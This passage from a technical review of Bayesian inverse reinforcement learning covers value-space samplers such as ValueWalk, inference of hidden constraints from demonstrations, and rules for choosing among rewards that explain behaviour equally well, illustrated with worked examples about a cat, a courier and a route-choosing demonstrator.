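| Smooth | Objective-space | 21.6 | 5.6 | 6 minutes |

(The printed formula for the spread divides the variance by 19, which would make anything above 41 degrees impossible. The reported averages go up to 54, so they are presumably the undivided angles.)

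With flat sides, each decision fits a range of objectives, so 50 decisions leave the posterior very wide, whereas on a smooth surface every objective has its own optimal decision. The running times differ so much because the decision-space sampler solves 1,000 optimisation problems for every proposal.

Each sampler analysed data generated by the error process it assumed, and only had to estimate the amount of noise. The coverage figures are good evidence that the samplers calculate what they should, but they don't measure coverage when the assumed error process is wrong, for example when an observer assumes objective-space error but the decision-maker sometimes presses the wrong button.

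### Sampling values instead of rewards

The softmax likelihood has the same computational problem as decision-space error, but worse. To evaluate a single candidate reward, the observer has to solve an MDP to get Q\*. Bajgar and colleagues point out that a sampler may have to do this thousands of times. PolicyWalk saves some computation by starting from the previous policy, but the amount needed still rises steeply with the number of states.

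Their method, ValueWalk, reverses the calculation. It proposes a table of Q\* values and works out the reward that would produce them:

r(s,a) = Q\*(s,a) − γ E[max Q\*(s′,b)],

where the maximum is over the actions b available in the next state. For example, suppose the sampler proposes values of 8.1 and 9 for staying and switching in the kitchen, and 10 and 9.1 for staying and switching in the study. With γ = 0.9, the reward for switching in the kitchen is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, and the reward for staying in the study is 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. The other two entries work out the same way, and the result is the cat's original reward of 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the study. Every table of Q\* values has exactly one reward and every reward has exactly one table, so the sampler misses nothing by searching among values.

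The sampler then evaluates the prior at the calculated reward and the softmax likelihood at the proposed values. It also needs a correction, the determinant of I − γP, because equal volumes of Q\* tables do not correspond to equal volumes of rewards. Here P contains the transition probabilities between state-action pairs when the agent takes the best action in each new state. The determinant changes only when the optimal policy does, and Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving it out made little difference in practice.

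Since the calculation no longer contains a planning problem, the observer can also compute how the posterior density changes with each value. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that uses these gradients, can take long steps and still land on probable values. Bajgar and colleagues also made a version of PolicyWalk that uses gradients, to separate the benefit of gradients from the benefit of sampling values. The table shows the seconds each method needed for the equivalent of one independent sample on square grids.

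| Grid | ValueWalk | PolicyWalk with gradients | PolicyWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 6 by 6 | 0.71 | 4.18 | 9.00 |
| 12 by 12 | 0.77 | 18.44 | 246.43 |

Gradients make PolicyWalk 13 times faster on the largest grid, and switching from rewards to values gives a further 24-fold speedup. The posteriors from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk did not differ significantly in statistical tests on the smallest grid, so the speedup doesn't seem to reduce accuracy.

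The idea of sampling values predates ValueWalk. Singh and colleagues sampled the optimal value of each state together with the demonstrator's random numbers, which let them avoid computing a difficult integral. They noted that the values determine the reward, and used the method to predict the moves of a person playing Tetris.

ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems. On three standard control tasks, including landing a simulated spacecraft, it took 2 to 19 hours, while AVRIL, an approximate method by Chan and van der Schaar (2021), took 1 to 5 minutes. But AVRIL keeps only one estimate of Q\* and fits the reward distribution around it, which makes the distribution too narrow. On the nine-state grid, it assigned extremely low probability to the true rewards of both the goal and the obstacle.

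Two other approaches also avoid solving an MDP for every candidate. In *KD-BIRL*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) assume that the observer has demonstrations from earlier tasks with known rewards, as a hospital might if its doctors wrote down the aims of past treatments. They estimate the likelihood of an action under a candidate reward from what demonstrators did in similar situations under similar rewards, giving closer matches more weight. The observer doesn't have to assume a formula for the errors, but does need earlier tasks that cover the plausible rewards. They prove that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on rewards equivalent to the true one.

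*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026), the direct successor to ValueWalk, replaces sampling with a faster approximation. It trains a neural network to output a normal distribution over Q\* values, including the correlations between them. Training makes the demonstrator's choices more probable while keeping the implied distribution of rewards close to the prior. The formula for the reward contains a maximum, and the largest of several normally distributed numbers is not normally distributed. The method therefore takes the maximum of two values at a time and replaces each result with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance. Bajgar and colleagues say theirs is the first Bayesian method for inferring rewards that can learn from raw pixels, which they demonstrate on two Atari games.

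The method may gain this speed by combining observations less accurately. Suppose a demonstrator takes each of two actions five times in the same state. The actions' Q\* values must be close, since a large difference in either direction would make five of the ten choices very improbable. But the training objective averages the probability of each choice separately. If the network's distribution includes large differences but favours neither action, each choice still has an average probability of one half, as it would if the two values were equal. The ten choices therefore don't rule out a large difference, and the resulting distribution can be too wide.

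## Explaining behaviour by hidden restrictions on action

When a demonstrator passes up a better option, the observer can suppose that the option was not allowed, instead of rejecting the reward, widening the tolerance or putting the choice down to error. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car behind a car that suddenly swerves. The self-driving car's software already has a good model of what drivers want, which is to follow the road and avoid collisions. An obstacle in the road explains the swerve much better than a sudden change in what the driver wants, so the self-driving car can take evasive action before its own sensors detect the obstacle.

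In this approach, the observer knows the reward and infers the hidden restrictions. Liu, Xu and colleagues explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that most methods assume a known reward because many combinations of rewards and restrictions would otherwise fit the same behaviour.

A restriction can be a rule or a physical limit. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a general model of a car that allows speeds of up to 500 km/h and accelerations of up to 12 m/s². A particular car never goes above 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and never accelerates at more than 4 m/s² because its engine is too weak. It is simpler to explain this behaviour by keeping the ordinary reward, such as reaching the destination quickly, and adding two restrictions than by inventing a reward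 that penalises driving at 101 km/h.

### Looking for what is missing

An observer who assumes the demonstrator is optimal can infer restrictions without using probabilities. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2019), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations*, generate trajectories that score better on the demonstrator's objective than the one it took. Each of these must break a restriction, since the demonstrator would otherwise have preferred it. For example, if a gardener walks around a garden when it would be quicker to cross a lawn and a flower bed, at least one of the two must be off limits. If the gardener also avoids a shortcut that crosses only the lawn, the lawn is off limits, and the flower bed may or may not be.

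Scobee and Sastry wanted a way to rank the restrictions that fit. They assume that the probability of a whole trajectory ξ is proportional to the exponential of its reward, as in the softmax choice model, but is zero if the trajectory breaks a restriction:

P(ξ|C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ breaks nothing in C, and 0 otherwise.

Here C is a proposed set of restrictions, R(ξ) is the total reward of trajectory ξ multiplied by the inverse temperature, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all trajectories that C allows. For N independent demonstrations, the likelihood of C is the product of their probabilities.

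Suppose a courier has four equally good routes: over the bridge, through the park, along the high street and through the tunnel. In three trips, the courier takes the bridge twice and the park once. Without restrictions, each trip has a probability of 1/4, so the likelihood is 1/64. If the high street and the tunnel are both forbidden, each trip has a probability of 1/2 and the likelihood is 1/8. Forbidding only one of them gives 1/27.

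If the courier now takes the tunnel once, every set of restrictions that forbids the tunnel has a likelihood of zero. This model eliminates a restriction after one violation, just as the zero-or-one likelihood over rewards eliminates a reward after one choice that the reward cannot explain. Scobee and Sastry stress that all the demonstrations must obey a restriction for their method to learn it.

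Among the restrictions that no demonstration breaks, the numerator exp(R(ξ)) is always the same, so the most likely set has the smallest Z(C). This set removes the most probability from trajectories that the observer expected but did not see. The absence of an attractive route is therefore stronger evidence of a restriction than the absence of a poor one. If one route has a reward of 10 and another 9, the unrestricted model gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. Three trips that all use the poorer route make a ban on the better one 51 times as likely as no restriction, while three trips that all use the better route make a ban on the poorer one only 2.6 times as likely.

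### Why the observer must not forbid everything unseen

Forbidding an unused option never lowers the likelihood of the observed behaviour, and raises it whenever the model gives that option some probability. Scobee and Sastry point out that an observer who may choose any set of restrictions can therefore always maximise the likelihood by forbidding every action that the demonstrator did not take. After a single trip over the bridge, such an observer would forbid the other three routes.

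They describe three remedies: considering only a library of plausible restrictions, penalising large sets, and adding restrictions one at a time until the improvement becomes too small. They use the last of these, with candidates that each forbid a single state, action or feature of the environment. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the share of trajectories, under the current model, that would use each candidate at least once.
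2. Discard the candidates that any demonstration has used.
3. Forbid the remaining candidate with the largest share, provided that this improves the fit to the demonstrations by more than a threshold.
4. Update the model and start again.

This greedy procedure may miss the best combination of restrictions, but after two rounds its choices remove at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair. After three rounds, they remove at least 70% as much as the best possible trio, and the guarantee never falls below 63% for any number of rounds.

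The threshold applies to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution of trajectories is from the observed one. When a new restriction removes a share q of the remaining probability, the divergence falls by −ln(1 − q). Scobee and Sastry use a threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm accepts any restriction that removes at least 9.5%. In the courier example, forbidding the high street removes a quarter, and forbidding the tunnel then removes a third of what is left, so the algorithm forbids both.

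Scobee and Sastry deliberately chose a stopping rule that does not depend on the number of demonstrations, so it treats three the same as three hundred. Extra data helps only because it gives the demonstrator more chances to use a permitted option. With few demonstrations, the rule can easily infer that an option is prohibited when the demonstrator just happened not to use it.

Stocking and colleagues, who extend the method to continuous movements such as those of a pendulum, recommend candidate regions of equal size because a larger forbidden region can explain away more of the odd behaviour. They divide the pendulum's angles and speeds into 100 equal cells. One intended use is to infer which joint movements a patient with back pain is avoiding.

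### The grid and the obstacle

Scobee and Sastry tested their algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid in which an agent travels from one bottom corner to the other and prefers short paths. From 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm correctly found a forbidden feature, then a forbidden action, then a forbidden state. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely make that move even if it were allowed. The algorithm inferred false restrictions more often with fewer demonstrations or a lower threshold.

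The simulated agents followed the model that the algorithm assumes, so this test mainly shows that the calculation works. In a harder test with 16 human volunteers, Scobee and Sastry first learnt a reward from people walking across an empty floor, then put an obstacle in the way and divided the floor into one-foot squares. The algorithm found the obstacle from the new walks, but it missed some of the squares that the obstacle covered and forbade three that were free. A higher threshold might have removed the three false restrictions, but it could also have missed more of the obstacle.

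The formula for P(ξ|C) is exact only when each action has one possible outcome. Otherwise, a demonstrator can end up in a forbidden state by chance. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) instead forbids actions whose risk of leading to such a state exceeds a limit, which the algorithm estimates from the risks the demonstrators took. For instance, a cyclist who may not ride on the grass could still use a narrow path with a 1% risk of swerving onto it. The limit must be high enough to leave at least one permitted action in every state next to the forbidden one.

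A list of forbidden states becomes unmanageable when states are continuous. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to environments with continuous states and reported that the restrictions they learnt also worked for agents with different bodies or rewards. Liu and colleagues describe the method as a neural network that estimates how likely each action is to be allowed in each state, with a penalty for forbidding too much.

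### A posterior over restrictions

A prior on restrictions also avoids forbidding everything unseen, and it takes the amount of data into account. Suppose the observer starts by giving each of the courier's routes a 10% chance of being forbidden, independently of the others. The bridge and the park are known to be allowed, which leaves four possible sets of restrictions. The table shows their probabilities after the original three trips, and after ten trips that used only the bridge and the park.

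| Forbidden routes | Prior | After 3 trips | After 10 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 62% | 6% |
| High street only | 9% | 16% | 11% |
| Tunnel only | 9% | 16% | 11% |
| Both | 1% | 6% | 72% |

After three trips, the set with the highest likelihood is still the least probable, and the tunnel has a 22% chance of being forbidden. After ten trips, that chance is 83%. These figures depend on the courier choosing afresh on each trip, not out of habit.

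*Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) presents a method for inferring a posterior over constraints in an MDP. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the method infers which states are restricted, together with the size of the penalty for breaking a restriction. It approximates the posterior with a random walk over combinations of restricted states and penalty size, solving the MDP for each proposed combination and calculating how probable the demonstrator's actions are.

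The likelihood is a product over single actions, so the observer doesn't need complete trajectories. Papadimitriou and colleagues say that partial trajectories and even unconnected state-action pairs are enough. They say the method also handles suboptimal demonstrations and uncertain outcomes, and report that it infers restrictions more accurately and produces safer policies than earlier methods. The posterior also shows where the observer is still unsure, which helps in choosing the next demonstration.

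A finite penalty makes violations improbable instead of impossible. (The survey's formula multiplies the penalty by the logarithm of zero, which would make every violation impossible whatever the penalty, so it is presumably a mistake.) Suppose the courier makes nine trips by the bridge or the park and one by the tunnel. These trips have a likelihood of zero under an absolute ban on the high street and the tunnel. If each of those two routes instead carries a penalty of 3, the ten trips are 31 times as likely as they would be with no restriction.

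*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) uses a similar sampler for demonstrations that a person has sorted into better and worse groups. At each step, the sampler picks one feature of the environment and proposes either a new yes-or-no label for it or a new penalty. The likelihood is higher for combinations under which the better group beats the worse one by a set margin. An occasional violation is useful here because a person can rank a demonstration that breaks a rule below one that obeys it.

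In large or continuous environments, most methods replace the exact posterior with a simpler distribution. Liu and colleagues describe one that models the degree to which each action is allowed in each state with a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that such methods usually return only the average restriction.

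Its own method takes a confidence level from the user and returns a restriction that should be at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. Suppose a trajectory's estimated permissibility follows a beta distribution with parameters 9 and 1, which has a mean of 0.9. At 95% confidence, the method would use the fifth percentile, 0.72. More demonstrations narrow the distribution and bring the fifth percentile closer to the mean, so the user can also tell when to stop collecting them.

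### Subgoals and local restrictions

All these methods assume that the observer knows the reward, and most apply the same restrictions throughout the task. *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2019) drops both assumptions. It divides a single demonstration into segments and infers a subgoal and a set of local restrictions for each. For example, a robot fitting a clamp over a pipe can move freely until it reaches the opening, but must then keep the clamp aligned with the pipe.

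The reward in each segment is 1 at the subgoal and 0 everywhere else. A restriction requires a feature, such as the angle between clamp and pipe, to stay close to its average value in that segment. The model assigns zero probability to moves into states that break the restriction and scales up the probabilities of the permitted moves. Within these limits, the demonstrator follows the softmax choice model.

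The observer doesn't have to fix the number of segments in advance. Under the prior, an observation joins an existing segment with probability proportional to the segment's size, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a parameter η. With nine other observations and η = 1, the chance of a new segment is 10%. The inference uses Gibbs sampling, which updates one group of unknowns while holding the others fixed. It alternates between assigning observations to segments and choosing a subgoal and restrictions for each segment. To keep the number of combinations manageable, Park and colleagues consider only observed states as subgoals and apply either all the restrictions on steady features or none.

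They gave each method one simulated demonstration with a straight pipe, then tested it from 100 random starting positions on the same pipe and on three new ones. All the methods used the same kind of trajectory planner. The table shows the number of successes out of 100. Where there are two numbers, the left one is for η = 0.001 and the right one is for η = 10.

| Method | Straight | 90° bend | 180° bend | Several bends |
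|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed reward | 100 | 100 | 16 | 0 |
| Maximum-entropy reward | 99 | 100 | 39 | 0 |
| Subgoals only | 100, 100 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Subgoals and restrictions | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 97, 98 | 95, 98 |

Adding subgoals did not help the subgoals-only method, even though it inferred 17 at the higher η. Points along a straight pipe contain no information about how to follow a bend, whereas "keep the clamp aligned with the pipe" applies to any pipe.

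This success depended heavily on the choice of features. Along a straight pipe, the clamp keeps a constant angle to both the pipe and the walls of the room. Park and colleagues included the angle to the pipe and left out features tied to fixed coordinates. If they had included the angle to the walls, the single demonstration would have equally supported restricting that angle, and the robot would have got stuck at the first bend. The experiment is good evidence that restrictions transfer well when the observer already knows which features could matter, but it doesn't show that one demonstration is enough to discover those features.

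Liu and colleagues still describe inferring rewards and restrictions together as relatively unexplored, and warn that it greatly increases the ambiguity. Park and colleagues limit the ambiguity by allowing only rewards for reaching a single state.

### Penalty or prohibition

Even an observer who knows the rest of the reward can't always tell a prohibition from a dislike. Liu and colleagues give an example with two routes to a goal. The shorter one passes through a particular state and is worth 10, while the longer one avoids that state and is worth 9. The demonstrator always takes the longer route, as we would expect if the state were forbidden or if entering it carried a penalty of more than 1.

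A penalty and a prohibition can lead to different behaviour if the rewards change. Suppose the penalty is 2 and the longer route is now worth only 7. The shorter route is worth 8 after the penalty, so an agent that learnt a penalty takes it, while an agent that learnt a prohibition still takes the longer route. Liu and colleagues conclude that a prohibition applies whatever the rewards and transition probabilities are, while a penalty may or may not keep the agent out.

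An observer might still prefer to learn a penalty because it is easier. The usual methods for learning restrictions solve three nested optimisation problems, for the restriction, its weight and the resulting policy. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask whether the observer could instead build the restrictions into the reward and use an ordinary reward-inference algorithm. Liu and colleagues discuss an earlier version of this idea, from *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and say that it makes learning more stable but the results harder to apply in new environments, as in the two-route example. Converting the penalty back into a restriction would require finding the right weight, which may be as hard as learning the restriction directly.

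Some restrictions are better described as penalties than as absolute limits. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) assigns penalties of different sizes to restricted actions, states and features. Speed limits arguably work as penalties. A driver who never exceeds 100 km/h on the way to work might do so when taking a badly injured passenger to hospital, which would be impossible if the car could go no faster.

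An observer learns most from situations in which breaking the supposed rule would greatly increase the demonstrator's reward. If the demonstrator breaks it, the rule was not an absolute prohibition. If the demonstrator obeys, an observer who assumes exact optimality can rule out any penalty for breaking the rule that is smaller than the forgone gain.

Suppose the observer initially considers a prohibition and a penalty equally likely, and assumes that a penalty is equally likely to be any size from 0 to 100. When the demonstrator passes up a gain of 1, the probability of a prohibition barely moves from 50%. It is 67% after the demonstrator passes up a gain of 50 and 91% after a gain of 90. Passing up a gain of 100 would make the prohibition certain, but only because the observer assumed that no penalty could be larger. Without an upper limit, some penalty could always explain the refusal.

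If the demonstrator makes errors, ordinary situations can also help distinguish a penalty from a prohibition, as long as the penalty is small. Under the softmax model with an inverse temperature of 1, a demonstrator with a penalty of 3 would mistakenly take the shorter of the original two routes 12% of the time. Fifty trips without this mistake would have a probability of 0.2%, so observing them would be strong evidence against a penalty of that size. With a penalty of 11, the mistake would happen about once in 22,000 trips, so fifty trips would look almost the same as under a prohibition.

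## Choosing among rewards that explain the behaviour equally well

Even if the demonstrator made no mistakes and could take every action, many rewards usually explain its behaviour. The zero-or-one likelihood is one for each of these rewards, so their relative probabilities depend only on the prior, however often the observer sees the same behaviour.

The choice matters when someone has to act for the demonstrator in a new situation. If the cat that walked from the kitchen to the study and stayed there has a reward that depends only on the room and lies between −1 and 1, the feasible rewards (R1 for the kitchen, R2 for the study) form a triangle with corners (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1). If the study is then shut, the owner has to put the cat either in the kitchen or in a hallway known to be worth −0.1 to it. Cats with rewards (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, 0.5) would both have walked to the study,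 but the first would now prefer the kitchen and the second the hallway.

Some methods plan with any feasible reward. Lazzati and Metelli call these best-case methods, because they work well only if the chosen reward is the true one. Others use a rule of thumb. Ng and Russell, for example, prefer the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from other policies. Lazzati and Metelli consider this rule justified mainly for imitation. More principled methods plan for the worst feasible reward, average over the feasible rewards, or use the most probable one.

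### Reporting the whole set

An observer can also estimate the whole feasible set and leave the choice of a reward until later, as Metelli and colleagues proposed in 2021. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, credit this change with a much better theoretical understanding of the problem. With a set as the target, we can ask how much data it takes to find it. According to Lazzati and colleagues in *Reward Compatibility*, the 2021 paper was the first to analyse this for an observer who can explore the environment, and Metelli and colleagues proved in a 2023 paper the first lower bound on the data that any method needs in the hardest cases.

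Lindner and colleagues impose two conditions to keep the estimated set of rewards from being too small or too large. Every reward in the true set must have a counterpart in the estimated set that leads to nearly the same values, so the observer can't just report a single feasible reward. Every reward in the estimated set must also have such a counterpart in the true set, which rules out reporting all possible rewards. If the observer can try any action in any state and ask what the demonstrator would do there, sampling every state-action pair equally often is enough to meet both conditions. The number of samples needed is proportional to the number of state-action pairs, and halving the permitted error quadruples it.

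In recorded data, the demonstrator may never visit some states. The offline paper therefore uses the looser definition of the feasible set from earlier, under which the demonstrator's actions in those states don't matter.

Untried actions are a harder problem, since the observer still has to know where they lead. Suppose a visitor always takes the left-hand door, into a room worth x. The right-hand door leads to a room worth either y or z, but nobody has recorded which. A reward explains the behaviour in both cases if x is at least as high as both y and z, and in neither case if x is below both. But if x = 0.5, y = 1 and z = 0, the reward explains the behaviour only if the right-hand door leads to the room worth z.

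Lazzati and colleagues therefore estimate two sets. The inner set is the largest learnable set inside the feasible set, and the outer set is the smallest learnable set that contains it. In the example, x must be at least as large as both y and z for the inner set, but at least as large as only one of them for the outer set. Checking a proposed reward against these sets gives one of three answers: it explains the behaviour, it doesn't, or the data are not enough to decide.

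With few recordings, even these two sets are uncertain. One of the paper's algorithms is deliberately pessimistic about whatever the data don't determine, so that with high probability its inner estimate contains only feasible rewards and its outer estimate contains all of them. This guarantee requires more data. The inner set is never empty, since a reward of 0 for the demonstrator's actions and −1 for all others always explains the behaviour. Learning anything more requires records of other actions, perhaps from someone less skilled. Lazzati and colleagues prove a negative result for observers who only have recordings of a demonstrator that always takes the same action in a given state.

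### Preparing for the worst reward

The owner has to decide where to put the cat without knowing which reward in the set is correct. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss over the set. If the owner chooses the kitchen, the worst case is R1 = −1, where the hallway would have been better by 0.9. If the owner chooses the hallway, the worst case is R1 = 1, where the kitchen would have been better by 1.1. The owner should therefore choose the kitchen. An owner willing to randomise can do better by choosing the kitchen 55% of the time, which limits the expected loss to 0.495 in either case.

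The argument for this rule is that the observer knows only that the true reward is in the set. A prior would add information the observer doesn't have, whereas the worst-case loss is a guarantee that holds for every feasible reward. If the guarantee is too weak to be useful, the paper recommends collecting more feedback where possible. It also notes that many imitation algorithms already follow this rule implicitly.

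However, the guarantee depends on how the observer bounds the rewards. Without any bounds, Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which every policy has an infinite worst-case loss, so the rule cannot choose between them. The exact bounds matter too, because the choice of the kitchen came entirely from the corner (1, 1), a cat that loves both rooms as much as possible. If no room can be worth more than 0.5 to the cat, the worst case for the hallway falls to 0.6, and the owner should choose the hallway instead.

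The worst case can also be hard to compute. A policy's loss is a convex function of the reward, because the best achievable value is the maximum of many linear functions of the reward. A convex function can have many local maxima on the boundary of a set, and finding the highest may require checking many of them.

### Averaging over the rewards

An observer with a prior can instead minimise the expected loss. This turns out to be simple, because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward. Let π be the policy that the agent will use in the new situation. Its expected loss over the posterior is

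E[V\*(r) − V(π, r)] = E[V\*(r)] − V(π, E[r]).

The first term on the right is the same for every π, so the agent minimises its expected loss by maximising V(π, E[r]), which means planning as if the posterior mean were the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the same rule for the robot that makes paperclips and staples. Lazzati and Metelli prove that it holds for any weighting of the feasible rewards, and for new environments with different transition probabilities, a different discount factor or a limit on some cost.

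With a uniform prior, the posterior mean for the cat is the average of the triangle's three corners, (−1/3, 1/3). The kitchen is worth −1/3 on average and the hallway −0.1, so this owner chooses the hallway, although there is still a 30% chance that the cat would have preferred the kitchen. The expected loss is 0.11 for the hallway and 0.34 for the kitchen.

Averaging does not focus on extreme rewards as the worst-case rule does, but its result depends on the scale of the rewards. A cat with rewards (−1, 1) has the same tastes as one with rewards (−0.1, 0.1), yet it counts ten times as much in the average. The observer therefore has to decide how strong the demonstrator's preferences might be, even though exactly optimal behaviour provides no evidence about this.

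### Uniform over rewards, uneven over policies

Lazzati and Metelli object that a uniform prior on a box, with every reward between −1 and 1, favours some policies before the observer has seen anything, even though it seems the obvious way to express ignorance. We can check this by working out what share of the prior makes each policy optimal, and for the cat these shares are very uneven.

| Policy | Rewards that make it optimal | Share of the prior | Mean reward (R1, R2) |
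|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the study and stay | R2 ≥ R1 | 1/2 | (−1/3, 1/3) |
| Go to the kitchen and stay | R1 ≥ R2 | 1/2 | (1/3, −1/3) |
| Stay in whichever room it is in | R1 = R2 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Switch rooms at every step | R1 = R2 | 0 | (0, 0) |

Only an indifferent cat would follow either of the last two policies. The rewards of indifferent cats form a line, which has no area, so the feasible set has a prior probability of zero. If the owner saw a cat stay in whichever room it was put in, dividing by that probability would be impossible. The means in the last two rows assume equal weight along the line.

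The shares can be uneven even when each action has its own reward. In Lazzati and Metelli's main example, an agent can stay in a first state or move permanently to a second, where it chooses between two actions at every step. When the discount factor is close to 1, the policies that stay in the first state have only a third of the prior. The agent compares one repeated reward in the first state with the better of two repeated rewards in the second, so moving is usually better.

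This isn't obviously a fault. If the rewards really are independent and uniform, two thirds of agents will move on, and an observer should expect them to. Lazzati and Metelli also prove that if the transition probabilities are drawn at random, every policy that takes one action per state gets the same expected share. The unevenness in a particular environment therefore reflects what the observer knows about that environment. The objection is more convincing when the observer chose the box only for convenience and has no reason to believe that rewards are spread evenly over it.

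### A prior that treats policies equally

Lazzati and Metelli replace the box with a region that gives every such policy the same share. It is easiest to understand through the explicit form from earlier, in which a feasible reward is

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] − L(s,a),

where L is zero for the demonstrator's actions and at least zero for all others. Instead of limiting r, they limit V to between −c₁ and c₁ and L to between 0 and c₂. These limits define a box of values and losses for each policy. Converting values and losses into rewards changes the volume of this box by a factor of |det(I − γP)|, where P contains the transition probabilities under that policy. Since the factor differs between policies, Lazzati and Metelli adjust c₁ for each policy by exactly the amount needed to cancel it.

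We can then find the posterior mean, which they call the reward centroid, without any sampling. For every V in the box, −V is also in the box, so the terms with V average to zero. For each action that the demonstrator passed up, L is uniform between 0 and c₂ and averages c₂/2. The mean reward is therefore 0 for the demonstrator's actions and −c₂/2 for the others. Rescaling and adding a constant gives

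- 1 for the demonstrated action in every visited state,
- 0 for the other actions in those states,
- 1/A for every action in an unvisited state with A actions, since each is equally likely to be optimal there.

For the softmax choice model, the centroid gives each action a reward equal to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the most probable action in the same state. If the demonstrator takes one action 80% of the time and another 20%, the actions' rewards are 0 and −1.39. This version assumes that the demonstrator visits every state.

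The observer doesn't need to know the environment to calculate any of this. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, the observer only needs to have seen every state the demonstrator visits. If there are 20 such states and each appears in at least 10% of trajectories, Lazzati and Metelli's bound guarantees the exact centroid from 60 trajectories with 95% probability, provided that each trajectory has at least as many steps as the environment has states. They also prove that an agent that plans with the centroid in the original environment has an optimal policy under the true reward.

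### The agent repeats what it saw

This simplicity is a drawback in a new environment. The averaging removed V, which measured how good each state was for the demonstrator, so the remaining reward only favours taking the same actions in the same states, whatever they lead to.

Suppose the effects of the cat's two actions are swapped, so that "switch" now leaves it where it is and "stay" takes it to the other room. An agent in the kitchen that uses the centroid as its reward earns 1 at every step by choosing "switch", so it never leaves. An agent that plans with the earlier mean of (−1/3, 1/3) chooses "stay" and goes to the study. That agent succeeds because its observer assumed that the cat's reward depends only on the room.

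Lazzati and Metelli's simulations used a similar reversal. On a 10-by-10 grid, a demonstrator moved right for a few steps and then stopped. In the new grid, each directional action moved the agent the opposite way, and some versions also made certain cells off limits. They compared the centroid's policy with a mimic, the policy whose visits to states and actions come closest to the demonstrator's. The two were quite similar at discount factors of both 0.7 and 0.95, and Lazzati and Metelli describe both as attempts to "re-play" the demonstrated actions. The main difference was that the mimic gives more weight to states the demonstrator visited often or early, while the centroid weights all visited states equally. Results were similar with demonstrators that chose actions at random.

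These simulations show what the agent does, but not whether the demonstrator would have approved of it. Lazzati and Metelli recount that in 2017 Fu, Luo and Levine considered a related reward, the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. Fu and colleagues found that it could lead to errors in new environments, and added assumptions to obtain a reward that transfers better.

Repeating the demonstrator's actions is a reasonable default if those actions have similar effects in the new environment. But Lazzati and Metelli describe their prior as a mathematical tool, not as a belief about where rewards come from. It would be hard to defend as a belief because its shape depends on the environment. An observer who watched the same demonstrator in two houses would start with a different prior in each, even if the demonstrator's tastes stayed the same.

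### Taking the most probable reward

Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), reject the posterior mean for a different reason. They point out that it averages over the whole space of rewards, including infinitely many that don't explain the behaviour, so the mean may not explain the behaviour either. They recommend the reward with the highest posterior density instead. Oh and Iyengar, in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), repeat the objection when they review Bayesian methods.

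Choi and Kim's example is a chain of five states with γ = 0.9. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns it to the left end. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the first action is optimal everywhere. The observer sees this action in all five states and must infer the two end rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. Choi and Kim use a softmax likelihood and normal priors centred on the true values, with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that plans with the posterior mean takes the second action at the left end, which contradicts the demonstration. An agent that plans with the most probable reward behaves correctly.

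This results from both the likelihood and the prior. If an agent at either end stays put when it tries to go further, the demonstrated policy is optimal only when the left-end reward is at most 0.26 times the right-end reward. The pairs that meet this condition form a thin triangle containing 13% of the possible pairs. Choi and Kim say that the prior mean is the true reward, but cutting such wide distributions off at 0 and 1 moves their means to about 0.47 and 0.54, far outside the triangle. Five choices were not enough to move the mean into the triangle under a softmax model that gives suboptimal choices substantial probability. With the zero-or-one likelihood and a uniform prior, the posterior mean is the centre of the triangle, with rewards of 0.09 and 0.67, and an agent that plans with it does what the demonstrator did. The same is true whenever the observer knows the full policy, because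 the feasible set is then convex and contains its average.

Choosing the most probable reward causes problems under the zero-or-one likelihood. A uniform prior gives every feasible reward the same density, so no single reward is most probable. Under a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, the all-zero reward is always the most probable, because it has the highest prior density and explains any behaviour. If the owner expects the cat to prefer the kitchen and uses a bell-shaped prior centred on (1, 0), the most probable reward after the cat walks to the study is (0.5, 0.5), the feasible reward nearest to (1, 0). Under this reward the cat is indifferent between the two rooms, so walking to the study is only just optimal.

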